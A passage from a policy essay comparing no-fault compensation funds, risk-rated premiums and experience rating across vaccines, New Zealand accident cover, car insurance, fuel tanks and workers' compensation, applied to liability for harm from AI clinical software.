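The health secretary can add or remove table injuries by regulation, after at least 180 days of public comment. In January 2021, the secretary issued a rule removing shoulder injuries, but the department later rescinded it. The Congressional Research Service notes press speculation that the current secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., may try to add autism or encephalopathy, a brain disorder. Opponents could challenge such a change in court.

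In October 2026, Kennedy launched a broader effort to document health problems after vaccination. It includes a new clinic, a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries, and a requirement that electronic health records include them, according to *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. These measures would probably increase the number of reports whether or not safety changed.

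Claims over COVID-19 vaccines go to a separate scheme for emergency products, which has a much broader bar on lawsuits. By 1 June 2026, that scheme had decided 8,004 claims and found 149, or about 2%, eligible for compensation, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). The two schemes cover different products and injuries, so their success rates are not directly comparable. But the gap shows that a legislature can give producers immunity without compensating many victims.

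### What one more injury costs the maker

The main programme gets its money from a tax of $0.75 per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents (HRSA, 2025). The tax is therefore $0.75 on a flu shot and $2.25 on a measles, mumps and rubella shot. Every maker pays the same rate, whatever its safety record.

Suppose a company sells 50 million doses of flu vaccine a year. At the programme's past rate of about three awards per million flu doses, those sales would lead to around 150 awards. The average award in fiscal 2025 was about $138,000, so they would total roughly $21m. The company pays $37.5m in tax. If it redesigned the vaccine and halved the injuries, the fund would save more than $10m a year, but the company would still pay $37.5m and so gain nothing through the fund.

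This example overstates the maker's influence, because the nurse's technique causes many of the shoulder injuries and no change to the vaccine would prevent them. But the nurse's employer doesn't pay the tax either. Only a patient who rejected the fund's decision, or withdrew a petition the fund hadn't decided by its deadline, could sue the employer.

The statute has one way to restore some of the maker's stake. Once the fund pays a victim, it takes over that victim's legal rights and can recover up to the amount it paid. If a contaminated batch injured 100 people, the fund could in principle pursue the maker for all 100 awards. But the fund only takes over rights the victims had, so it cannot recover anything where the Act protects the maker.

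The tax does better on how much vaccine gets used. From fiscal 2006 to 2024, the fund spent about $3.7bn, or about 66 cents per dose distributed, and the tax is at least 75 cents per dose. The price of a dose therefore includes roughly the average cost of compensating its injuries, though not the harm that health insurers pay for. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting in *Bruesewitz*, noted that makers pass the tax on to buyers and saw no evidence that it reduces sales.

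Flat levies should at least be cheap to run. Since 1988, the fund has paid lawyers about 13 cents for every dollar it has paid to victims. Shavell puts the administrative cost of ordinary liability at a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. In fiscal 2025, the fund paid lawyers 45 cents per dollar, because legal fees have grown while the average award has shrunk from about $780,000 in 1998. The fund's figures exclude the cost of the government's own lawyers, medical reviewers and special masters.

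### Hannah Bruesewitz's claim

Hannah Bruesewitz was about six months old when she received a DTP shot in April 1992. She began having seizures within 24 hours and had more than 100 over the next month. Her parents filed a petition in April 1995. The original table listed her condition, residual seizure disorder, but the health department had removed it the month before. A special master rejected the claim in 2002, though the family received $126,800 for legal costs. In 2005 her parents sued Wyeth, which had bought Lederle, and argued that Lederle should have used a safer design.

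The Act protects a maker from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper warnings. Six justices, led by Justice Scalia, read this to mean that any side effect of a properly made and labelled vaccine counts as unavoidable, so nobody can sue over the design. Justices Sotomayor and Ginsburg disagreed and would have protected a maker only if no feasible alternative design could have removed the side effect without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness.

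| Cause of the injury | Can the victim sue the maker after going through the fund? |
|---|---|
| A badly made batch | Yes |
| Inadequate warnings | Yes, but a maker that followed federal rules has a strong defence |
| A design less safe than it could have been | No |

The justices also disagreed about what would make companies improve their vaccine designs. The majority pointed to other parts of the Act. The health secretary must promote vaccines with fewer and milder side effects, a national programme coordinates research and testing, doctors and manufacturers must report adverse events, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can revoke a vaccine's licence. Scalia added that taxing manufacturers to pay for a fund while leaving them exposed to lawsuits over vaccine design would hardly bring them back into the market.

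Sotomayor replied that nothing in federal law requires a maker to improve a vaccine as science advances. The FDA reviews the designs that companies submit without considering whether a better one was available. It can revoke the licence of an unsafe vaccine, but not simply because a vaccine could be safer. She added that competition adds little pressure to improve, because most childhood vaccines have only one or two makers, which may have little reason to change a product that already earns good profits.

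On incentives, the dissent seems to have the better argument. The majority called the dissent's doubts about the agencies "probably questionable, but surely beside the point", since the Court only had to work out what Congress had enacted. Its stronger objection was that the dissent's test would require a judge to decide how much more an alternative could cost, or how much less effective it could be, before it stopped counting as feasible. Strict liability would avoid that question, but fear of unlimited strict liability was part of why the makers had left.

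### What keeps vaccines safe without design suits

A vaccine maker answers to regulators at almost every step. Its licence specifies how it must make the product, and it normally needs the FDA's approval to change the method. The Supreme Court counted more than 90 FDA manufacturing regulations, including rules on plumbing and ventilation. Under the *Public Health Service Act*, the maker must keep a history of each batch and report within 24 hours any safety test that reveals a substantial public health hazard. Doctors must record the maker and batch number in the patient's file, so investigators can trace a cluster of injuries to its source.

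These rules mostly catch mistakes in production, but reports of side effects, together with official recommendations, can also force a change of design. In 1998, Wyeth introduced RotaShield, the first American vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Within a year, doctors had reported 15 cases of a dangerous bowel obstruction to the national reporting system. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause in July 1999, and Wyeth withdrew the vaccine that October. Wyeth lost the whole product, and that loss may well have exceeded any damages it would have owed.

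Polio vaccination changed in a similar way. The oral vaccine contains a weakened live virus that can, very rarely, cause polio. From 2000 the CDC recommended only the injected vaccine, which cannot cause the disease. In total, the fund has compensated 158 claims for the oral vaccine and 11 for the injected one.

Unlike a stake in each injury, the threat of losing a market gives a maker a strong reason to avoid side effects serious enough to trigger a withdrawal, but much less reason to fix milder ones that regulators already tolerate. The threat also depends on agencies that work. In March 2026, a federal court found that Kennedy broke the law when he remade the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines, and its injunction has since kept the committee from meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post.

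Comparing vaccine injuries before and after 1988 would not settle whether the Act made vaccines safer or more dangerous. The Act created both the compensation claims and the duty to report injuries, so counts of claims and mandatory reports do not exist for the years before it.

The evidence on innovation is better. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) studied three American policies that made particular vaccines more profitable, including the 1986 Act. New clinical trials for the affected diseases rose about two and a half times relative to comparable diseases. This suggests that makers did not stop developing vaccines once they faced fewer lawsuits. But the estimate combines the Act with two policies that increased demand, and makers may run trials for vaccines that work or sell better without being safer.

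Both sides can cite the replacement for DTP as evidence. In 1981, Japan began using an acellular pertussis vaccine, which contains purified parts of the bacterium and causes fewer reactions. The FDA licensed one for older children in 1991 and for infants in 1996, and Wyeth stopped making the old vaccine in 1998. The safer vaccine therefore reached the US market after Congress had limited lawsuits, but companies had begun work on it when lawsuits were at their height.

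### New Zealand without injury suits

New Zealand went much further than the United States. In 1967, a royal commission led by the judge Owen Woodhouse called the negligence action "a form of lottery" in its report, *Compensation for Personal Injury in New Zealand*. Two people with the same injury could receive full damages or nothing, depending on whether they could find someone at fault and prove it. The commission proposed to cover everyone for every accident, at work or elsewhere, and to abolish the negligence action for these injuries.

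New Zealand's scheme opened on 1 April 1974 and is now governed by the Accident Compensation Act 2001. People with cover cannot sue for compensation in a New Zealand court. They can still seek exemplary (punitive) damages, but in *Couch v Attorney-General* (2010) the Supreme Court limited these to deliberate or reckless conduct, so a company that was merely careless does not pay them.

The hospital patient who bled after a wrong dose of enoxaparin would have a fairly simple claim in New Zealand. A doctor would send a form to the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the state body that runs the scheme. Since 2005, patients have not had to show that anyone made an error. The treatment must have caused the injury, which must not have been a necessary part or ordinary consequence of it. The law also covers failures of equipment used in treatment, which might include clinical software. The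 ACC would pay for care and rehabilitation, 80% of lost earnings after the first week, and a lump sum for any lasting impairment.

Who pays for an injury depends on where it happened and whether the victim has a job:

| Injury | Who finances the compensation |
|---|---|
| At work | Employers and the self-employed, through levies on pay that vary by industry |
| On the road | Vehicle owners and drivers, through licence fees and a petrol levy |
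| Elsewhere, to someone with a job | Workers, through a levy on earnings |
| Elsewhere, to someone without a job | Taxpayers |
| From medical treatment | Workers and taxpayers |

None of the firms behind the clinical assistant appears in the last row. The hospital, the fine-tuner and the developer would each pay levies on their own staff's wages if they employed people in New Zealand, but the patient's bleed would not raise those levies. All three therefore have a stake of zero, even though the patient has a better chance of compensation than under a negligence rule.

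### What the maker of a faulty machine pays

Suppose a saw with a badly designed guard injures a factory worker who earns NZ$1,500 a week and misses 11 weeks of work. The employer pays 80% of the wage, NZ$1,200, for the first week. The ACC pays the same amount for each of the other ten weeks, a total of NZ$12,000, plus the cost of treatment. If the levy depends only on industry and payroll, and the employer accounts for 1% of the wages in its industry group, the employer eventually bears about NZ$120 of this NZ$12,000.

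The saw's maker bears none of the injury's cost. Experience rating would raise the factory's levy, not the maker's. The factory might choose a safer saw next time, so the maker could lose sales, but only if buyers can tell a good guard from a bad one.

New Zealand has several times changed its policy on experience rating, which ties an employer's levy to its own claims. The Woodhouse commission wanted a uniform levy on employers, but Parliament kept different rates for different industries. Reforms in 1992 added experience rating to the industry rates. From July 1999, private insurers covered work injuries and set their own premiums. A year later, a new government returned the business to the ACC and dropped experience rating, which a later government restored in 2011. Some large employers can also pay their own workers' claims in exchange for a lower levy, so they bear nearly all of a claim's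 cost for as long as they remain responsible for it.

From 2015 to 2019, New Zealand's accident scheme charged owners of cars with poor crash-safety ratings a higher levy than owners of safer cars. This was the closest the scheme came to charging for a product's safety, but owners paid the levy, so it affected manufacturers only through demand.

Makers still face other pressures. A customer can claim for damage to property or demand a refund, and the government can order a recall. Companies that design or make equipment for workplaces owe safety duties under the Health and Safety at Work Act 2015. A company that breaches such a duty and exposes someone to a risk of death or serious injury can be fined up to NZ$1.5m, or NZ$3m if it was reckless, and it cannot legally insure against the fine. These fines are a form of fault-based liability to the state, and they require an inspector to notice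 the fault and a prosecutor to prove it.

### Accidents after 1974

Most research on how the scheme affects safety is about roads, and the two best-known studies disagree. *Deterrence in Tort and No-Fault* (Brown, 1985) found no sign that New Zealanders drove worse once they could no longer be sued for injuries. *No-Fault and Road Accidents* (McEwin, 1989) compared jurisdictions in Australia and New Zealand and estimated that abolishing negligence suits raised road deaths by about 16%.

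Both results are hard to trust, partly because of the timing. In December 1973, the government cut the speed limit on open roads to 50 miles an hour because of the oil crisis, and fuel prices were rising sharply. Road deaths fell from 843 in 1973 to 676 in 1974. Almost nobody would credit the end of lawsuits for that fall, which could easily hide a modest increase in careless driving. McEwin's comparison accounts for changes that affected every jurisdiction, but only New Zealand and Australia's Northern Territory had abolished the suits entirely, so anything else unusual about those two places could explain the result.

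Even a reliable estimate for drivers would be weak evidence about companies. Drivers in New Zealand had carried compulsory injury insurance since the late 1920s, so they paid little in damages for a crash even before 1974. Careless drivers also risk their own lives, whereas a developer's engineers are not usually among the people a faulty model injures.

Hospitals are a closer comparison, since patients, not staff, bear the harm. Davis and colleagues (2002), in *Adverse Events in New Zealand Public Hospitals*, reviewed medical records and linked 12.9% of admissions to an adverse event. An earlier study found 16.6% in Australia, where patients can sue. The figures suggest that ending lawsuits did not make New Zealand's hospitals far more dangerous than Australia's. But reviewers in the two countries may have applied different thresholds, and neither study measured rates before and after New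 Zealand's law changed.

The record at work looks worse. In 2013, a government-appointed taskforce reported that New Zealand's rate of fatal work injuries was about twice Australia's and nearly six times the United Kingdom's. One likely cause is that farming and forestry, which are dangerous everywhere, make up a large part of New Zealand's economy. Another is weak inspection. Inquiries after the explosion that killed 29 men at the Pike River coal mine in 2010 found serious failings in the regulator, and the government replaced it in 2013.

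That overhaul also makes the return of experience rating in 2011 a poor test, because the new regulator might have caused any later fall in injuries. Claims could also fall without any change in injuries. The ACC covers accidents at home as well, so a worker who strains his back at the factory can say it happened in the garden. He loses only the first week's pay, and his employer keeps a clean record. An AI fund with experience rating could face the same problem if a hospital could describe a software failure as a doctor's mistake.

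### Whether AI firms have an equivalent

Both schemes remove most or all of a maker's liability for injuries caused by its design. To keep makers careful, the vaccine scheme relies mainly on licensing, close surveillance and the threat of losing the market. New Zealand's scheme relies partly on domestic product regulation and partly, it seems, on the law of other countries.

Cars, medicines and machines sold in New Zealand mostly come from companies that design them for much larger markets, where injured people can sue. A carmaker is unlikely to fit worse brakes for a country of about five million people just because its courts do not award damages for injuries. New Zealand's bar also applies only in its own courts, so an injured person may be able to sue a foreign maker abroad. The country can therefore abolish product injury suits and still benefit from the care that suits elsewhere encourage.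 If the United States abolished such suits for AI, it would remove that incentive in the developers' home market, and few other countries could make up for the loss.

The vaccine programme's protections would be hard to reproduce quickly for AI. No federal statute requires an American developer to prove that a general-purpose model is safe before release, although some medical software needs the FDA's approval. A vaccine maker must keep to the process in its licence, while a developer may change a model many times a year. AI also has no general counterpart to the batch number in a patient's file. If the hospital does not record which version of the assistant recommended the dose, nobody can later check whether that version made the same mistake elsewhere.

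The *Bruesewitz* rule, which bars design claims against vaccine makers, would also fit AI poorly. Vaccine makers remain liable for bad batches because a court can compare a batch with the licence. AI software has few equivalents of a bad batch, since every customer of a given version normally receives the same model. Its dangerous errors mostly come from choices about training, testing and release, which are matters of design. A fund that copied the vaccine rule would therefore bar most of the suits that could make a developer pay for unsafe choices.

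## What happened to accidents when liability was pooled or unpooled

Some American states and Canadian provinces changed who pays for car, fuel-storage and workplace accidents while their neighbours did not. This makes accidents before and after the change easier to compare than under the vaccine fund or New Zealand's scheme, neither of which allows a clean comparison.

### No-fault car insurance

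In most US states, a person injured in a crash has to show that another driver was careless to be paid by that driver's insurer. Massachusetts changed this in 1971, and by 1976 sixteen states had adopted no-fault rules. Under these rules, each driver's own insurer pays for that driver's injuries, whoever caused the crash. Drivers can sue only if an injury passes a threshold, which some states set in dollars and others by the injury's severity. A careless driver therefore faces fewer claims than under the old rule.

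Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, tested whether no-fault limits on lawsuits made the roads more dangerous, using data from every state between 1970 and 1998. Most no-fault states made insurance compulsory when they limited lawsuits. To separate the two effects, Cohen and Dehejia compared these states with states that had compulsory insurance but no limits on lawsuits. They also controlled for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes in each year, and influences such as unemployment and the share of young adults. They concluded that limiting lawsuits raised road deaths by about 6%.

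NBER published this working paper, but its summary of the study, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), reports that deaths rose by about 10%, or 5,160 to 6,450 a year. The paper's text gives 2,400 to 3,200. Neither document explains the difference, but the summary's range probably comes from the paper's main table, which estimates that no-fault limits add 2.58 deaths a year per 100,000 people. In a country of 200 to 250 million people, that is exactly 5,160 to 6,450 deaths. The paper's lower range is 6% of the 40,000 to 53,000 Americans who died on the roads each year.

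The summary's larger figure therefore matches the statistical estimate better, although the journal version (Cohen and Dehejia 2004) kept the 6%. Both ranges overstate how many deaths could have occurred, because they apply the effect to the whole country when only a minority of states had no-fault rules.

The estimate is also less precise than either percentage makes it seem, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 4.0 extra deaths per 100,000 people. When Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the years close to each change in the law, the estimate fell to 0.76, with an interval from about −0.9 to 2.4, so they could no longer rule out zero effect.

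Another weakness is that the result depends on few states. The method compares each state with itself over time, so the estimate for no-fault comes mainly from states that had compulsory insurance with limits on lawsuits in some years and without them in others. By the dates in the paper, there were only about half a dozen, including Massachusetts, New York, Georgia and Nevada. New York made its change in 1974, when fuel shortages and a new national speed limit were also changing how people drove. Adjusting for nationwide changes removes the average effect of those events, but not any difference between their effect in New York and in other states.

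### Other estimates for the same laws

Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001), in *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance*, also found higher rates of fatal accidents under no-fault. They studied all states from 1982 to 1994 and allowed for the possibility that states with unusual accident rates were more likely to choose no-fault. Their result relies heavily on adjusting for other differences between states. Knowledge at Wharton reports that they adjusted for factors including speeding, alcohol consumption, young drivers, rural highways and access to emergency care.

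Those adjustments matter because the unadjusted figures conflict. No-fault states had about 23% more injuries per mile driven over those years. But in Cohen and Dehejia's data, which cover a longer period, they had fewer deaths, at 2.1 per 100 million miles compared with 2.4 in other states.

*The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents in the United States* (Loughran 2001), a RAND Corporation study, found no evidence that fatal accidents rose in the sixteen states that adopted no-fault. It covered accident rates from 1967 to 1989, starting several years before the first state changed its law. Earlier findings also conflicted. Cohen and Dehejia describe a 1982 study by Landes that found more deaths under no-fault, a 1986 study by Zador and Lund that repeated the analysis with more years of data and found the opposite, and two others that found no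 significant effect.

The true effect could plausibly be small. As in New Zealand, drivers had a reason to be careful because carelessness put their own lives at risk. Most no-fault states also allow lawsuits over deaths, so the reforms left drivers' liability for killing someone largely intact. If deaths rose, it was probably because the habits that cause minor crashes also cause fatal ones. Insurers in many no-fault states could still charge more to drivers with a record of traffic violations, so bad driving continued to cost money even when nobody sued.

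Cohen and Dehejia also studied compulsory insurance, which moves the cost of a crash from an uninsured driver to a pool. They estimate that when such laws cut the share of uninsured drivers, deaths rise by 2% for each percentage point. This is what moral hazard predicts, but the evidence is weak. In their longer data set, introducing compulsory insurance had no measurable effect on deaths.

These studies are relevant to AI as a comparison of fault-based and no-fault liability when insurers can set individual premiums under both. Their results are consistent with either a modest loss of safety under no-fault liability or no loss.

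### A flat fee for leaking fuel tanks

Michigan's fuel tanks are a better test of how a pool charges its members. In the late 1980s, the US government required gas stations and other owners of underground fuel tanks to show they could pay to clean up a leak, normally with at least $1m of cover. Many stations could not find affordable insurance, so Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a state fund to pay for cleanups and damage to neighbours. Owners paid a registration fee, typically $100 a year per tank, but most of the money came from a tax on motor fuel.

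The fee was the same for a new double-walled tank as for a rusting steel tank from the 1960s. By the mid-1990s, claims had bankrupted the funds in Michigan and Illinois. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund running. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) used official records of about 236,000 tanks to track leaks. The figures below are annual leaks per 100 facilities, including closed ones.

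| State | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (changed to private insurance) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Leaks fell everywhere because federal rules required owners to replace or upgrade old tanks by the end of 1998. But they fell by 1.53 more per 100 facilities in Michigan than in Illinois, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that Michigan avoided about 3,200 leaks over eight years and saved around $400m in cleanup costs.

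The estimated number of leaks prevented depends on the assumption about how Michigan's leak rate would have changed without private insurance. If it would have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, rather than by the same number of leaks, then private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks. That is still about 27% of the leaks Michigan would otherwise have had.

Victims could benefit from the state fund without proving carelessness, and private insurance also paid for cleanups whether or not the owner had been careless. The reform therefore kept no-fault payment but changed what owners paid for it.

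### How the insurers did it

The insurers based premiums on the condition of the owners' tanks. Yin and colleagues report that one large insurer charged a base premium of $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and ten times that for the oldest single-walled tanks. In 1997, three insurers quoted between $825 and $1,350 a year for a modern three-tank system. For an unprotected steel system from 1975, one refused coverage and the others quoted $3,800 and $5,610.

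These prices made some precautions profitable. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more than a basic one but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value. Replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year early cost the owner about $2,700, mostly in interest, and cut that year's premiums by about $3,300. Under a flat fee, replacing them early brought no such saving, so the owner had a financial reason to wait.

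By contrast, the insurers did little to penalize owners for past leaks. A leak raised the premium by 10% to 20%, or at most $600 a year for a station paying $3,000. Even if the surcharge lasted ten years, it would total at most $6,000, about 5% of an average cleanup. A $5,000 deductible would bring the owner's share to roughly 9%. The larger incentive came from the difference in premiums between safe and unsafe equipment, which owners faced before any leak occurred.

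About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout. Their leak rate fell from 8.08 to 3.51 per 100 in Michigan and from 6.27 to 3.72 in Illinois. Michigan's stations also cut the number of tanks they used by 16%, while Illinois's stations barely changed theirs and kept more tanks past the age of 20.

The other half came from station closures. The stations that closed in Michigan were more likely to leak and seem to have closed sooner, although Michigan did not lose a larger share of its stations than its neighbours did. In Illinois, many old stations stayed open until the federal deadline forced them to close.

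### Could Michigan's leaks have fallen anyway?

Michigan had more old tanks than its neighbours, so its leak rate had more room to fall. That could explain why the rate fell to Illinois's level, but it does not easily explain why it then stayed lower in most years.

Owners may also have hidden more leaks once a report could raise their premiums. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because an owner who failed to report a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day and would probably be found out. Inspectors visited more than 30% of Michigan's facilities each year, buyers normally tested a site before purchase, and anyone who removed a tank had to check the ground beneath it. Once Michigan announced that its fund would close, owners also had a reason to search for old leaks and claim for them before it did. This would have raised the rate for 1994 and made the later fall look larger. But Michigan's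 rate had also been above Illinois's in every earlier year.

The published margins of error are very small, at about 0.15 leaks per 100 facilities for the difference between states, but they account only for mistakes in the records. The main uncertainty is whether something else happened in Michigan around 1995 that affected leaks, because only one state changed its rule and only two serve as comparisons. Yin and colleagues note that nine more states later closed their funds, and say a similar result in those states would be the best confirmation.

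### Workers' compensation

Workers' compensation has a much longer history and provides evidence on both no-fault payment and pricing. In the early twentieth century, injured American workers had to prove that their employer was careless. Even workers who proved this often lost if a colleague had contributed to the accident or the danger was a known part of the job. Between 1911 and 1920, most states replaced these lawsuits with fixed benefits that employers paid regardless of fault.

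Chelius (1976), in *Liability for Industrial Accidents*, found that deaths from machinery fell in states that adopted workers' compensation. But Fishback (1987), in *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace*, found that deaths in coal mines rose when states adopted it.

Both results make sense given who could prevent the accidents. Factory owners could put guards on the machines, and now had a reason to because every injury cost them money. Coal miners worked in small groups, far from any supervisor, and decided how long to spend propping up a roof. Employers had little influence over that decision, and miners were now better compensated if they were hurt. No-fault liability improved safety when it put the cost on the party that controlled the danger. In an AI supply chain, that party may be the developer for one kind of error and the hospital for another.

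In *Compensation Mechanisms for Job Risks* (1990), Moore and Viscusi studied the modern system by comparing death rates across American states and industries. They found fewer deaths where benefits were higher, since higher benefits make each death or injury more expensive for employers. They estimated that workplace deaths would be up to a third higher without workers' compensation.

That estimate should be treated with caution because states with generous benefits may also have stronger unions or better inspectors. Also, if workers' compensation disappeared, workers would presumably regain the right to sue, so employers would still face liability. The study is good evidence that employers respond when injuries cost them more, but much weaker evidence on whether no-fault benefits are better for safety than lawsuits.

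### Experience rating

Most American employers buy insurance for these benefits, and the insurer adjusts the premium of all but the smallest to reflect past claims. In simplified form, the employer pays

*(1 − Z)E + ZA*

where *E* is the average cost of claims for a firm of its size and industry, *A* is the cost of its own claims, and *Z* is a number between zero and one. Insurers call *Z* the credibility of the firm's record. It is close to one for a huge employer, whose claims are numerous enough to reveal how safe it is, and close to zero for a small one, whose claims are mostly a matter of luck.

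*Z* is also roughly the share of an injury's cost that the firm pays through future premiums. If *Z* is 0.05, an injury that costs the insurer $100,000 will add about $5,000 to the firm's premiums. If it is 0.9, the same injury will add about $90,000. Large and small employers therefore have very different incentives to prevent injuries under the same no-fault law.

Ruser (1985), in *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, used this difference to test whether experience rating works. When a state raises benefits, workers at any firm have more reason to file a claim, but only firms with experience-rated premiums pay much more for each injury. Ruser found that higher benefits were associated with higher recorded injury rates in American manufacturing, but less so in industries with larger firms. This pattern would be expected if experience rating made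 firms more careful, but also if large firms were better at keeping injuries out of the records.

Deaths are harder to hide than injuries. Bruce and Atkins (1993), in *Efficiency Effects of Premium-Setting Regimes under Workers' Compensation*, found that death rates in Ontario's forestry and construction industries fell after the province introduced experience rating for them in 1984. The study covers only two industries in one province, and forestry has few deaths in any single year, but the reform changed the premiums for a no-fault scheme without changing who could claim from it.

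Quebec made a similar change for drivers in 1978, when it abolished lawsuits over road injuries and set up a public insurer, to which drivers contributed at flat rates. Cohen and Dehejia cite a study by Devlin that found more road deaths after the reform. In 1992, the insurer began charging drivers more if they had penalty points for traffic offences. *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* (Dionne, Pinquet and colleagues, 2011) estimates that this cut traffic violations by 15%. The estimate covers violations rather than accidents, but unlike the American car insurance reforms, the 1992 change kept no-fault payment fixed and altered only the price.

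### Preventing injuries or contesting claims

A firm can reduce its experience-rated premium by preventing injuries or by disputing claims. Hyatt and Kralj (1995), in *The Impact of Workers' Compensation Experience Rating on Employer Appeals Activity*, found that Ontario employers appealed decisions on workers' claims more often when their premiums were experience-rated.

Experience rating seems to lead firms both to work harder on safety and to manage claims more aggressively. Thomason and Pozzebon (2002) found both responses when they surveyed firms in Quebec for *Determinants of Firm Workplace Health and Safety and Claims Management Practices*. Some claims management helps workers, such as finding lighter duties for someone with a bad back, but some only makes valid claims harder to win.

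A fall in claims can therefore overstate how much experience rating has improved safety. Studies of deaths are more reliable, and so are data on Michigan's leaks, because contaminated soil stays in the ground where inspectors can find it later. An AI error usually leaves no such trace outside the firms' own records.

### No-fault payment is not a flat levy

The table sorts these changes by what happened to the fault rule and to the price.

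| Change | Did victims have to prove fault? | How did the payer's cost depend on its own risk? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car insurance, 1970s | Yes before; not for smaller injuries after | Insurers could vary premiums before and after | Some studies found more deaths, some no effect and one fewer |
| US workers' compensation, 1910s | Yes before, no after | More injuries cost employers more, though insurance weakened the link | Fewer machinery deaths, more coal-mine deaths |
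| Michigan fuel tanks, 1995 | No before or after | Not at all before; through risk-rated premiums after | Leaks fell by at least 20% more than in neighbouring states |
| Ontario forestry and construction, 1984 | No before or after | Only through the industry's rate before; through the firm's own claims after | Fewer deaths |
| Quebec drivers, 1992 | No before or after | Flat contributions before; higher for offenders after | 15% fewer violations |

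Removing the need to prove fault had mixed effects on safety. Tying payers' contributions to their own risk, without changing the fault rule, improved safety in all three cases. There are only three studies, each with weaknesses, but their results are consistent with the earlier comparison of two pools, in which only the experience-rated levy gave the hospital a reason to pay for the pharmacist's check.

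New Zealand's levies and the American vaccine tax fund no-fault payments, and they vary little or not at all with a product's own safety record. A legislature can adopt either feature without the other, so critics of no-fault schemes may sometimes be blaming the wrong one.

### Rare accidents and short records

Experience rating would work poorly for AI developers because it needs many accidents. Before 1995, Michigan had more than 1,600 fuel leaks a year. Suppose a careful AI developer causes one serious accident every 20 years on average and a careless one causes one every 10. If accidents arrive independently, 78% of careful developers would have a clean record after five years, but so would 61% of careless ones. A fund that charged developers based on these records would mostly reward luck.

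In workers' compensation terms, *Z* should be close to zero for such accidents. Raising it would give developers a larger financial stake in preventing them, but would also expose careful developers to large bills by chance. A developer that has released several new models in those five years can also reasonably argue that its old record covers products it no longer sells.

A large hospital group might record enough everyday errors, such as dosing mistakes, each year for its own claims to give a useful estimate of its risk. Experience rating could therefore work for deployers, and perhaps for fine-tuners with many customers, some years before it worked for developers.

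### Charging for precautions

Michigan's insurers avoided most of this problem by basing premiums on equipment, such as whether a tank had two walls, instead of waiting for leaks. An AI fund could do the same for some precautions, such as whether a hospital has a pharmacist review high-risk orders or whether a fine-tuner's product includes a separate program that checks each dose.

It is much less clear what a fund should ask about a general-purpose model. Steel corrodes slowly, and engineers understand why. Yin and colleagues cite a study of several hundred Californian facilities in which more than 75% of leaks came from tanks or pipes over 15 years old. A fund would need to know which features of a model predict harm as reliably as age predicts leaks, and those features would have to predict harm in the next model too.

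Pricing the wrong feature could make matters worse. If developers paid a lower levy for passing a particular test, they would have a reason to train their models for that test, whether or not this made the models safer in use. By contrast, a second wall provides protection even if a station owner installs it only to save on premiums.

### Whose premium should rise?

When fuel leaked from a station, investigators often could not tell which tank had leaked. This did not matter to the insurer, because one owner paid the premiums for all the tanks. When an AI clinical assistant recommends the wrong dose, the developer, the fine-tuner and the hospital each pay their own premium, so someone must decide whose to raise.

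Workers' compensation avoids the question by always charging the employer, and an AI scheme could likewise always charge the hospital. That would be cheap to run, but unless the hospital could pass the cost back to the developer by contract, the developer would be in the same position as the maker of the faulty saw in New Zealand.

Dividing each claim according to responsibility would give all three firms a stake, but it would also lead to more disputes. Ontario's employers could argue only that the worker's claim was wrong. An AI firm could also argue that the claim was valid but belonged on another firm's record. The patient might be paid promptly while the firms fought over the surcharge for years, and the scheme would lose part of the saving in legal costs that makes no-fault payment attractive.

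### Losses larger than the cover

Tank owners in Michigan needed at least $1m of cover, and an average cleanup cost $125,000, so insurers expected to pay nearly all of a typical loss. Premiums could therefore reflect almost the full benefit of a safer tank. They would reflect less of the benefit of preventing a very large accident, because an insurer prices only the part of the loss that it might have to pay.

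Suppose a precaution halves a developer's yearly risk of an accident that would cause $10bn of harm, from 1% to 0.5%, which prevents $50m of expected harm a year. If the developer has $1bn of cover, the precaution reduces the insurer's expected claims by only $5m a year, so even a perfectly informed insurer can lower the premium by no more than that. The developer might spend more to protect its own assets, but if those were small, it could still decline to buy the precaution at $20m a year, even though that is clearly less than the expected harm it would prevent.

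A public pool could promise to pay more than any private insurer, but its size alone would not restore the incentive to invest in safety. It would have to charge developers in advance for all the expected harm, based on an estimate of a risk that may never have materialised. This difficulty did not arise with gas stations, and the studies of cars and workplaces do not help with it.

A fund would also have to withstand pressure from the firms it charges. State fuel funds could often refuse to pay owners who had broken the technical rules, but an official at the Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that they did not always do so. Owners and legislators had come to see the money as an entitlement, and refusing it would have left the pollution in the ground. An AI fund could avoid leaving harm unrepaired by paying every victim in full and recovering the cost through a higher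 levy on the firm, but the firm would have just as much reason to lobby against the increase.

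## When shared liability makes firms monitor one another

An outside fund would struggle to tell a safe AI model from a dangerous one. Other AI firms know the technology better, and collective liability gives them a reason to monitor one another, because each pays when another fails. If they can also reward or exclude one another, sharing the cost of harm may raise safety effort.

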